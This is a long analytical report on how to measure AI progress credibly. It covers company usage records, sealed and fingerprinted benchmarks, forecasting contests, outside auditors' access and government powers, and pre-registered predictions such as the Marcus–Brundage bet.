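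Slow adoption has the opposite effect, because a model may be able to do work that nobody has asked it to do. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and by October, $2,400. Some of that rise came from better models. These researchers work for a company that builds the agents, and an insurance office with strict data rules will surely take longer to adopt them.

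Gains also shrink when AI speeds up only part of a job. If half of a researcher's week is coding and AI makes that half ten times as fast, the same work takes 55% of the time, so output rises about 1.8-fold. Making the coding a hundred times as fast would only about double output. Coding benchmark scores could improve greatly between those two points with little effect on output, unless AI also got better at the other half of the job.

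An employer could test whether a model is overrated or underused by drawing tasks at random from its backlog, before anyone has decided which are suitable for AI, and giving them to people who are good at working with agents. If the agents fail, the benchmark overstated what the model can do. If they succeed at work that the staff still do by hand, the model is capable of the work and the limit is adoption.

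Usage records could also help if they include the model version. If success rises for months on the same mix of tasks while the model stays the same, people are learning to use it or have built better tools around it. A jump in the week a new model arrives is more likely to come from the model. A company could run a better test by giving a new model to half of its teams, chosen at random, a month before the rest. Comparing the two groups would show directly whether teams get more done with the newer model. Nobody would have to work without AI, which avoids METR's recruitment problem.

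### What outsiders can repeat

| Evidence | What it can establish | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI caused a change in speed or output, for those people and tasks | Yes, at high cost, if people will accept the random assignment |
| Company records | What staff delegate and how often agents succeed, across a huge number of tasks | No, only the company has the sessions |
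| Survey | What people believe they gain | Yes, METR has published its questions, though another sample may answer differently |

Trials give the best evidence of whether AI causes a gain, but they are small and quickly go out of date. They also become more expensive as models improve, because METR has to pay for the extra hours people need when they work without AI. Surveys are cheap and could run every year. METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than the workers do.

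Company records cover the most work, but they are easy to misread. For example, more lines of code can mean longer code for the same job. Ten developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they were allowed to use AI as on tasks where they weren't.

Different companies' records aren't comparable either. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. OpenAI's 46% is instead a success rate on tasks that researchers had already chosen to delegate, so the two numbers can't show which company's agents are more useful.

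OpenAI could let an outside group check its classifier without publishing its researchers' sessions. The group would see a few hundred sessions, drawn at random from a pool that includes those discarded as uncertain, and reviewers who don't know the classifier's verdicts would judge each task's length and outcome. If they agreed with the classifier, its success rates would deserve much more trust. The reviewers could also say whose hours the time bands measure, which would show how much of Naam's 33-fold gap comes from how time is measured.

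## Who could run tests that neither side controls?

A group that checked OpenAI's classifier would still be looking at work that OpenAI's researchers had chosen to delegate. To compare models from different companies, or this year's models with last year's, someone outside those companies has to set the test. There are three main designs for such a test.

| Design | What goes in | Who sees the questions | Distortion it removes | Main cost |
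|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Secret questions and access to a model | The organisers, and sometimes the developer's servers | Most contamination and tuning to the test | Outsiders can't look for faulty questions |
| Independent rerun | A dated model version, a harness and a budget | Anyone, if the test is public | Flattering setups and selective reporting | Computing, and contamination remains |
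| Forecasting contest | Questions about future events | Everyone who enters, once a question opens | Contamination, because nobody has the answers | Weeks or months of waiting |

### Sealed tests at the ARC Prize Foundation

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two versions, a model gets a puzzle and returns a grid as its answer. The third consists of games that the model has to work out by playing. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, 25 of the games are public and 55 are "semi-private".

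Under its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models by sending tasks to outside servers, usually the developer's own. It requires the companies running them to keep no data but admits that tasks may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It uses a separate private set, open to very few people, for its prize competition.

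To detect leaks, the foundation compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If models used to score higher on the public tasks and the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, but the gap can also narrow as models approach full marks on both. On ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so a leak of the semi-private games should widen the gap.

The test code is open to anyone, and the foundation publishes the models' outputs or replays of their games. Each score comes from a single run costing at most $10,000. If each of the 55 games were either won or lost, the score of a model that won half of them would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 55)), so small differences between models mean little. The spending cap keeps the test affordable for a small non-profit, but it may lead to low scores for models that need more computing to do their best.

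The foundation's donors include AI companies. It discloses all donations, gives sponsors no access to the hidden tasks, and keeps staff with a stake in a company out of decisions about that company's models. It also publishes the result for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, even if the sponsor objects. This deadline would never apply to a model that stays inside the company, like Anthropic's internal Model 2, because such a model has no release date.

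### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

Testers could avoid sending their questions to the developer by running the model on their own computers, but companies rarely hand over a frontier model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried using a secure enclave instead, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its owner can't read it. The chips also sign a record of the software the computer is running. Both sides check that record, then the company loads its model, the tester loads its questions, and only the results come out.

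In the pilot, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested it with unused questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions. The encryption slows computing by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

The tester still had to trust Google a lot, because Google owned the model, rented out the machine and ran the service that verified the chip's record, and the tester couldn't inspect some of Gemini's code. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, acknowledge these gaps, and AVERI accepted them. The pilot also used a small model on one graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together.

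### A public test can leak, and a sealed one can hide mistakes

Two versions of GSM8k, an old public set of school maths problems, show both dangers. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on a fresh set of similar problems, which suggests that they had learned the old ones. Other researchers corrected the faulty questions in the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the uncorrected set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. Outsiders could correct GSM8k only because it was public. The faulty problems in FrontierMath, which was mostly secret, went uncorrected for a year and a half.

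Cruz and Aji propose keeping questions secret only until the exam is over, as the mathematics Olympiads do. Developers would know the rules and budgets in advance, but not the type of task. They would freeze their models before the exam, and the organisers would run every model in the same harness. Afterwards the organisers would publish the questions, the grading code and the harness. People who wrote questions couldn't enter a model.

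Such an exam can be used only once, and the next year's may be harder or easier. To measure progress, the organisers would have to run last year's models on this year's questions too, so companies would need to keep old models available.

Another option is to generate new questions by computer for every test. *EnigmaForge* (2026) does this with puzzles hidden in stories, so there is no fixed list to leak. But a developer with the generator can produce a million practice puzzles and train a model on them.

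### How a fingerprint of the questions helps

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, which serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The organisers of a sealed test can use it like this:

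1. They finish the questions, answers and grading rules.
2. They add a secret random string, or "salt", to each item and compute its fingerprint. Without the salt, someone who guessed a short question could confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint.
3. They publish the fingerprints before any model takes the test.
4. They test the models and publish the scores.
5. They release some or all of the items with their salts, and anyone can recompute the fingerprints and compare.

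If the fingerprints match, the organisers can't have changed those questions after seeing which models did well. But they could still have written bad questions, or passed them to a friendly developer before the test.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics, already uses a fingerprint to fix its 1,200 hidden items. Its creators run models on those items at developers' request and, if the items leak, can generate a new set from a new secret key.

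Organisers who want to keep most questions secret can release a sample, but they shouldn't choose it themselves, because they could pick the questions they know are sound. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a scheme in which the organisers first register the questions' fingerprints with several independent servers. The sample is then determined by a random number issued after they register, from a public network that issues a new one every three seconds.

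If Epoch AI had opened a random tenth of FrontierMath's 350 problems this way, those 35 would have included about 15 of the 147 that its audit later corrected or removed. Reviewers would still have had to spot the errors, and Epoch AI could no longer have used the 35 as secret questions. The method is poor at finding rare faults. If a test has only one bad question, a 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it.

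Organisers could also cheat by registering several versions of the same test and showing only the one with the best sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten items in a set of 1,000 are bad, a 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten. With five such samples, the chance that at least one misses all ten rises to 88%. To prevent this, their scheme ties each test to a name agreed in advance, and the servers accept only one version under that name.

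*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) describes a pilot from August 2026 that fingerprinted graders' scores rather than the questions, so it is less relevant to sealed questions than it may sound. Three models answered 58 questions, and seven models graded the answers, once without being told which model wrote each answer and once with that information. In the proposed system, a grader records a fingerprint of its score on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, before it learns which model wrote the answer. The grader then reveals the score, and the ledger checks that it matches the fingerprint.

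Pardasani and Singh showed on a test ledger that this locking procedure runs. Their evidence that graders need it is weaker. They compared 36 pairings of a grader with an author across two broad groups of questions, and three differences had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about two. They call the study a pilot and say many of the results need replication, and that a grader might recognise an author by its style. No AI company took part, and the scheme would not reveal faulty or leaked questions.

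### Reruns with everything fixed in advance

Organisers who set the questions in advance can still favour one model by giving it better tools or more attempts. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, in which testers register the model, tools, budget, stopping rule and statistical analysis before the run. Every audit they start, finished or not, uses up part of an error allowance set beforehand. If an allowance of 5% is spread evenly over five audits, each has to pass a 1% threshold, so testers gain nothing by abandoning the bad ones and keeping the best.

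The most useful rerun for the argument over AI's limits would give this year's and last year's models the same test on the same day. The tester should use several budgets, because a small budget can hide what a newer model does with more time, and an unlimited budget can make extra spending look like progress. The tester should also decide beforehand when to repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. Cruz and Aji suggest one retry for a temporary fault and none otherwise.

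A rerun on public questions still can't separate ability from memory, so the strongest design combines a fixed setup with sealed questions.

### What benchmarks can still do

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a new book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and he has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. The article's best example is ImageNet, an image-recognition test on which a neural network beat the other programs by a wide margin in 2012. That result helped start the deep-learning boom.

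ImageNet could do this because people only needed a ranking, and some faulty questions won't change the order if one model is far enough ahead. When the best models score close together, a few bad questions can decide the order. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the gaps between adjacent agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified are smaller than the errors in its tests.

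Hu blames much of this on pass/fail scoring, which throws information away. ALE-Bench awards programs points, as in a contest. If every run that beats the median human counts as a pass, the top ten agents tie, but their points still differ. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on the quantity the tests had discarded. Partial credit could therefore make some saturated benchmarks useful again without new questions, at least for tasks where a result can be better or worse, not just right or wrong.

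### Questions whose answers don't exist yet

No developer can train a model on the answer to a question about next month. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests in which AI bots put probabilities on future events, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question.

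| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

with both probabilities being those given to what actually happened. A score of −20 is what the bots would get if they gave the outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 61%. For −0.26, the professionals would have given it 50.13%. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time.

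Contamination can't explain the bots' improvement, because the outcomes didn't exist when developers trained the models. In the spring contest analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts, so the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus also chose the bot team using the bots' results on questions that the professionals hadn't answered, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. The bots did have one small advantage, because they forecast in the last hour and a half of a three-day window and could read the latest news.

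This is good evidence that AI forecasting improved a lot between mid-2025 and early 2026. But the bots' makers also improved their search tools and prompts, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from better models. Metaculus's other leaderboard is better for that question because it runs many models with the same prompt. A tie between teams also doesn't mean that every bot is as good as a professional. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

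In mid-2025, the table could have suggested that the bots were falling behind. The score has risen since then, but there is little reason to expect it to keep rising at the same rate, because some events are close to unpredictable. If both teams are already near the best possible forecast, the score will stay near zero even if the models improve.

A second test, ForecastBench, gave a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with people who have excellent forecasting records. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that AI forecasts tied to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when it overreacts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable, and scoring the bots separately on questions with no betting market would test it.

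Forecasting contests take time and money. Metaculus pays bot makers $175,000 a year in prizes, according to its *FutureEval* (2026), and also needs professionals to compare the bots with. The contests test only forecasting, so a good result is weak evidence that a model can repair software.

### How much should an outside tester see?

Two proposals from January 2026 would give outsiders more than a login. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

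- **Black box:** the tester can ask questions and read the answers, with little other information.
- **Grey box:** the tester also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and gets substantial information about the model.
- **White box:** the tester has full access to the model, can train it further, and gets comprehensive information.

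Testers also need enough time. The UK's AI institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues worry mainly that poor access will make testers miss dangerous abilities, but it also affects the dispute over limits. Poor access tends to make models look weaker than they are, because a model may refuse a task due to a safety filter, or a tester may run out of time before finding a good harness.

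In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing whole companies rather than only their models, with four levels of assurance. At the first, roughly the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

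These audits would cover safety and security, not the pace of progress. But auditors with access to a company's training processes, computing use and staff could also answer many of the questions METR's redactions left open. The company could publish a shortened report and give the full one to a regulator.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments confidentially collect figures such as how companies divide their computing power, and perhaps publish only industry totals. That would protect trade secrets if enough companies took part. If only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

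### Who pays the tester?

A company that pays its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts, and wait before moving between an auditing job and an AI company. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees company auditors. They want urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in a larger market for evaluations.

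Refusing payment helps, but a tester may still depend on the company for access, as METR does with Anthropic. A company that pays can also attach conditions, like the secrecy in OpenAI's FrontierMath contract. It would be safer for every large developer to pay into a common fund and for a separate board to choose the testers, so that no company could punish a bad result by withholding its fee. The law would still have to guarantee access, or a company could pay and refuse to hand over the model.

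Contact with an evaluator can also cause trouble inside a company. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers in October for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. They say one of them, Tomek Korbak, was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

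### What governments can demand

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "appropriate". They think their three levels of access match the standards the code mentions.

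In the United States, an executive order from June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The legal analysis site Lawfare argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the framework works like licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials may learn a great deal from testing the models, but sceptics and optimists can't use the results while they remain secret.

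Britain's institute has tested models before release, but it relies on companies' cooperation and may get only a few days for testing, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

All three governments mainly look for dangers, and a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may show little about whether AI in general is slowing down. To measure a slowdown, the Commission could run the same sealed test on each new model with the same budgets, and publish every score and the fingerprint of the questions. It has the power to evaluate the models, but would have to repeat the test for several years.

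## What would each side have to predict in advance?

Even if the Commission ran the same sealed test every year, both sides could interpret each result to fit their view after seeing it. One reader would take a rise from 40% to 50% as steady progress, and another as diminishing returns. A claim can only fail the test if someone says beforehand which scores would count against it.

In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, risked being wrong by stating in advance what METR should find for Claude Mythos Preview if the model marked a real jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he put the figure at a time horizon of about 6 hours at 80% success, which would be six months of progress in two months. METR then measured 3 hours 6 minutes. That was about double the record from a few weeks earlier, an hour and a half, so an optimist could have presented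 it as proof of an acceleration if Todd had not already written down 6 hours.

### What the two sides have to write down

A prediction that both sides can score needs five things:

- a quantity, meaning a named version of a test with a stated harness and computing budget
- a date, and whether the model must be on sale by then or only exist
- a source for the measurement, so that nobody can shop around for a friendlier score
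- a threshold
- a rule for what happens if someone withdraws or changes the test, or if it saturates

Both sides would have to predict a result by the same deadline. In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. But they had used different deadlines, the end of 2025 and that summer's contest, as Christiano explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The difference didn't affect the outcome, because models from Google and OpenAI reached gold standard at the contest. If a model had first done so in October, it would have met only the later deadline.

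The threshold turned out to be a poor one anyway. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. A medal therefore depended mostly on which problems the organisers picked.

A threshold can also be out of reach. In a survey run by the AI Digest, the median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the benchmark's faulty tasks limit an honest model to about 84%. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' persuasion abilities. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so the organisers had to void the question.

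### The record so far

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on political questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd is more bullish than most forecasters, but he still underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In August 2025 he forecast that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. Epoch AI's repairs to the test in June may explain part of the difference, but the best score on the old version had already reached 40%, above his forecast, by the end of 2025.

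Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts in the AI Digest survey. Most of the survey's 421 respondents were fairly junior AI professionals who expected dramatic progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what a standing panel expected this spring.

| Who forecast | Question | Forecast | Result |
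|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey respondents | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey respondents | Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey respondents | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
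| Median expert | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Median superforecaster | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | about 2054 | 2026 |

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted what happened, and according to Todd, Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

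The timing of Todd's exercise makes underestimates easier to find. A forecast for the end of 2026 that is too low fails as soon as a model passes it, but one that is too high can't fail until the year is over. Todd expected the leading companies to have $225 billion in annualised revenue by then, which may turn out to be too high, but nobody can confirm that before January. The AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem, because Epoch AI scored it after 2025 had ended, and its errors were more evenly split. The median forecast was about right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

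The most dramatic predictions about AI have mostly been too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker of high-profile predictions, found that four of the five settled by September were wrong. One was Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus had correctly doubted this prediction and offered to bet against Musk, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million.

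*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, though by a smaller margin. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own creators at the AI Futures Project, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. However, the group's published graph of time horizons contained an error. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the underlying model. Although the group had tried hard to be specific, it left two predictions of time horizons in circulation, and growth kept pace with one of them.

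### What the record says about next year

Sceptics who expected benchmark scores to level off in 2025 or 2026 did badly. That should lower our confidence in the same forecast for 2027, but by less than if each miss were independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. If most forecasters did that, their misses came from the same mistake about whether the faster trend would last.

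There is some evidence that forecasters were already underestimating AI progress in 2022. In a tournament that year with 169 participants, superforecasters and subject experts were equally accurate over 38 questions on AI, pandemics, climate and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

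Forecasters who learn from their errors may also overcorrect. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that during 2025 researchers behind *AI 2027* moved their dates for human-level AI later, and that in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier again. Someone who now adds a year's worth of progress to every forecast because last year's were too low could easily end up too high.

The record is even weaker evidence about the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, tried to find out where forecasters disagree by asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to follow from various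 hypothetical test results.

### Marcus against Brundage

The best-known public bet between a sceptic and an optimist dates from 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film and answer questions about it
2. Do the same for a new novel
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
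5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
10. Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The seventh, eighth and ninth tasks allow little or no human involvement. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity chosen by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 / 22,000). In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But both men promised to donate their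 money whoever wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charity.

Marcus wins if AI fails at least three of the tasks. For example, he would win if judges rejected its books, screenplays and discoveries, even if it did every other task perfectly.

The tenth task looks closest to being met. Anthropic's AI-produced Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a much bigger job than most papers would be. But after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, Marcus and Brundage changed it to a test on 20 papers, and the AI must get all of them right. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The new version also includes only papers that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics and require at most N pages of extra reading, with N listed as "TBA".

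Progress on games is harder to judge. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), but that game is over 20 years old and Marcus asked for new ones. Agents using software built for Slay the Spire 2, a recent card game, won 6 of 10 runs on the easiest setting and none of the 21 runs played two difficulty levels higher.

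For code, the result could depend on what "reliably" means. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on certain software jobs that take people years, as long as the results are easy to check. At 90% reliability, it predicted a limit of jobs that take people hours or days. The judges would also have to decide how many obituaries or legal briefs an AI must write without errors to count as reliable.

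The recent mathematical results make the ninth task less far-fetched than it seemed in 2024. To award it, the judges would have to count a theorem as a scientific discovery and conclude that people had done very little of the work. Books and screenplays look furthest off, and *Hurtling through 2026* still describes AI writing as poor.

The panel of judges has broad discretion, can consult anyone, and may take months. That keeps a technicality from deciding the bet, but nobody can work out the winner from public data. Some bettors concede before a ruling. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, bet against rapid progress with criteria such as scoring above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Matthew Barnett conceded the following year, before he had formally lost, because he no longer thought he could win except on a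 technicality.

### A sealed test with 400 questions

Suppose an independent organisation has a sealed test of 400 questions, on which the best model now scores 40%. The sceptic predicts that in a year the best model will score at most 45%, and the optimist predicts at least 60%. The standard error of the present score is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 400) ≈ 0.0245

or about 2.5 points, and it stays close to that anywhere between 40% and 60%. The two thresholds are 15 points apart, or six standard errors, so luck is very unlikely to turn one result into the other. With only 25 questions, the standard error would be about 10 points and the test would be nearly useless.

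The thresholds should follow from the claims. Suppose the best score was 22% a year ago and is 40% now. Another gain of 18 points would bring it to 58%, and an equal step on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index would bring it to 61%. So 60% is a reasonable threshold for "as fast as before" on either scale, and 45% would mean progress at about a quarter of the old pace.

If the best model's true ability next year is exactly 45%, its score will be above 45% by chance about half the time, and the sceptic's correct prediction will be judged wrong. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on a margin of two standard errors, or 5 points.

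| Score in a year | The sceptic's prediction | The optimist's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 45% or less | Holds | Fails |
| Above 45%, up to 50% | Missed, but luck could explain it | Fails |
| Between 50% and 55% | Fails | Fails |
| From 55% to just under 60% | Fails | Missed, but luck could explain it |
| 60% or more | Fails | Holds |

A score of 52% would refute both predictions. It would mean AI had improved at a little over half the old pace, and both sides would be tempted to say it supported them. A score of 45% would support the sceptic but would not show that progress had stopped, because it would still be an improvement of two standard errors.

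Now suppose that the organisers allow $1 of computing per question this year, and that next year the developer quietly spends $10.

| | $1 per question | $10 per question |
|---|---|---|
| This year's best model | 40% | 52% |
| Next year's best model | 48% | 60% |

At either budget, the new model is only 8 points better than the old one, so the old model's 40% should be compared with 48%, not 60%. The difference between 48% and the sceptic's prediction could be due to chance, whereas comparing 40% with 60% would make it look as if the optimist had won. Even with 4,000 questions, which would bring the standard error under a point, the published gain would still be 12 points too large.

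The organisers can prevent this by measuring the spending themselves and rerunning the old model at both budgets. An optimist may object that making good use of $10 is an ability too, which is fair if newer models gain more from the extra money. In that case the prediction should name the larger budget from the start.

### One prediction for each version of the limits claim

The test above covers stagnation. The versions about scaling, ceilings and usefulness need different measurements. The thresholds below are examples that the two sides could negotiate.

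| Version | The limits side predicts | The other side predicts | Source, and what happens if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | A run with ten times the compute, started by the end of 2027, has a loss of at least 2.45, where smaller runs predict 2.38 | The loss is at most 2.40 | An auditor measures the loss on text chosen beforehand. If the company abandons the run, the auditor publishes the loss up to that point |
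| Stagnation | The best model on sale on 1 December 2027 scores at most 45% on the sealed test | It scores at least 60% | The organisers run it at a fixed budget. If questions leak, they use a reserve set and test the old model on it too |
| Ceiling | By the end of 2028, no language model finishes NetHack in more than 10 of 100 new dungeons | One finishes at least 50 | The organisers supply the harness. A program that the model writes during the game counts as the model's own play |
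| Usefulness | In a trial in March 2028, teams given the newest model complete at most 3% more accepted work than teams with last year's | They complete at least 15% more | An outside group assigns the teams at random. If a company drops out, its results up to then still count |

The stagnation version is the easiest to write, and outsiders can test it on any model that is on sale. The scaling version is just as precise, but testing it requires a company's help. The AI Futures Project tried to score whether anyone had trained a much larger model than GPT-4.5 by early 2026, but couldn't say with confidence.

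Usefulness is hard to test because someone has to define "accepted work", and a result from software teams may not hold for nurses or lawyers. Public financial figures are easier to check, but they don't measure usefulness directly. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one of the criteria is that Nvidia's revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. One bettor put the chance of a crash, as they had defined it, at about a quarter, and the other put it at 4%. Nvidia's revenue measures spending on chips, which could collapse after a building boom even if the models were getting more useful.

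The ceiling version of the claim is the hardest to turn into a testable prediction. A sceptic who says "never" sets no date, so if their NetHack prediction holds through 2028, it has been right only up to then. AGI has no agreed test, so the Forecasting Research Institute asks when more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists, under a detailed definition. If that happens this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A vote settles the question, but it measures what the panel believes, and no one can score the forecast for about two decades unless AGI arrives early.
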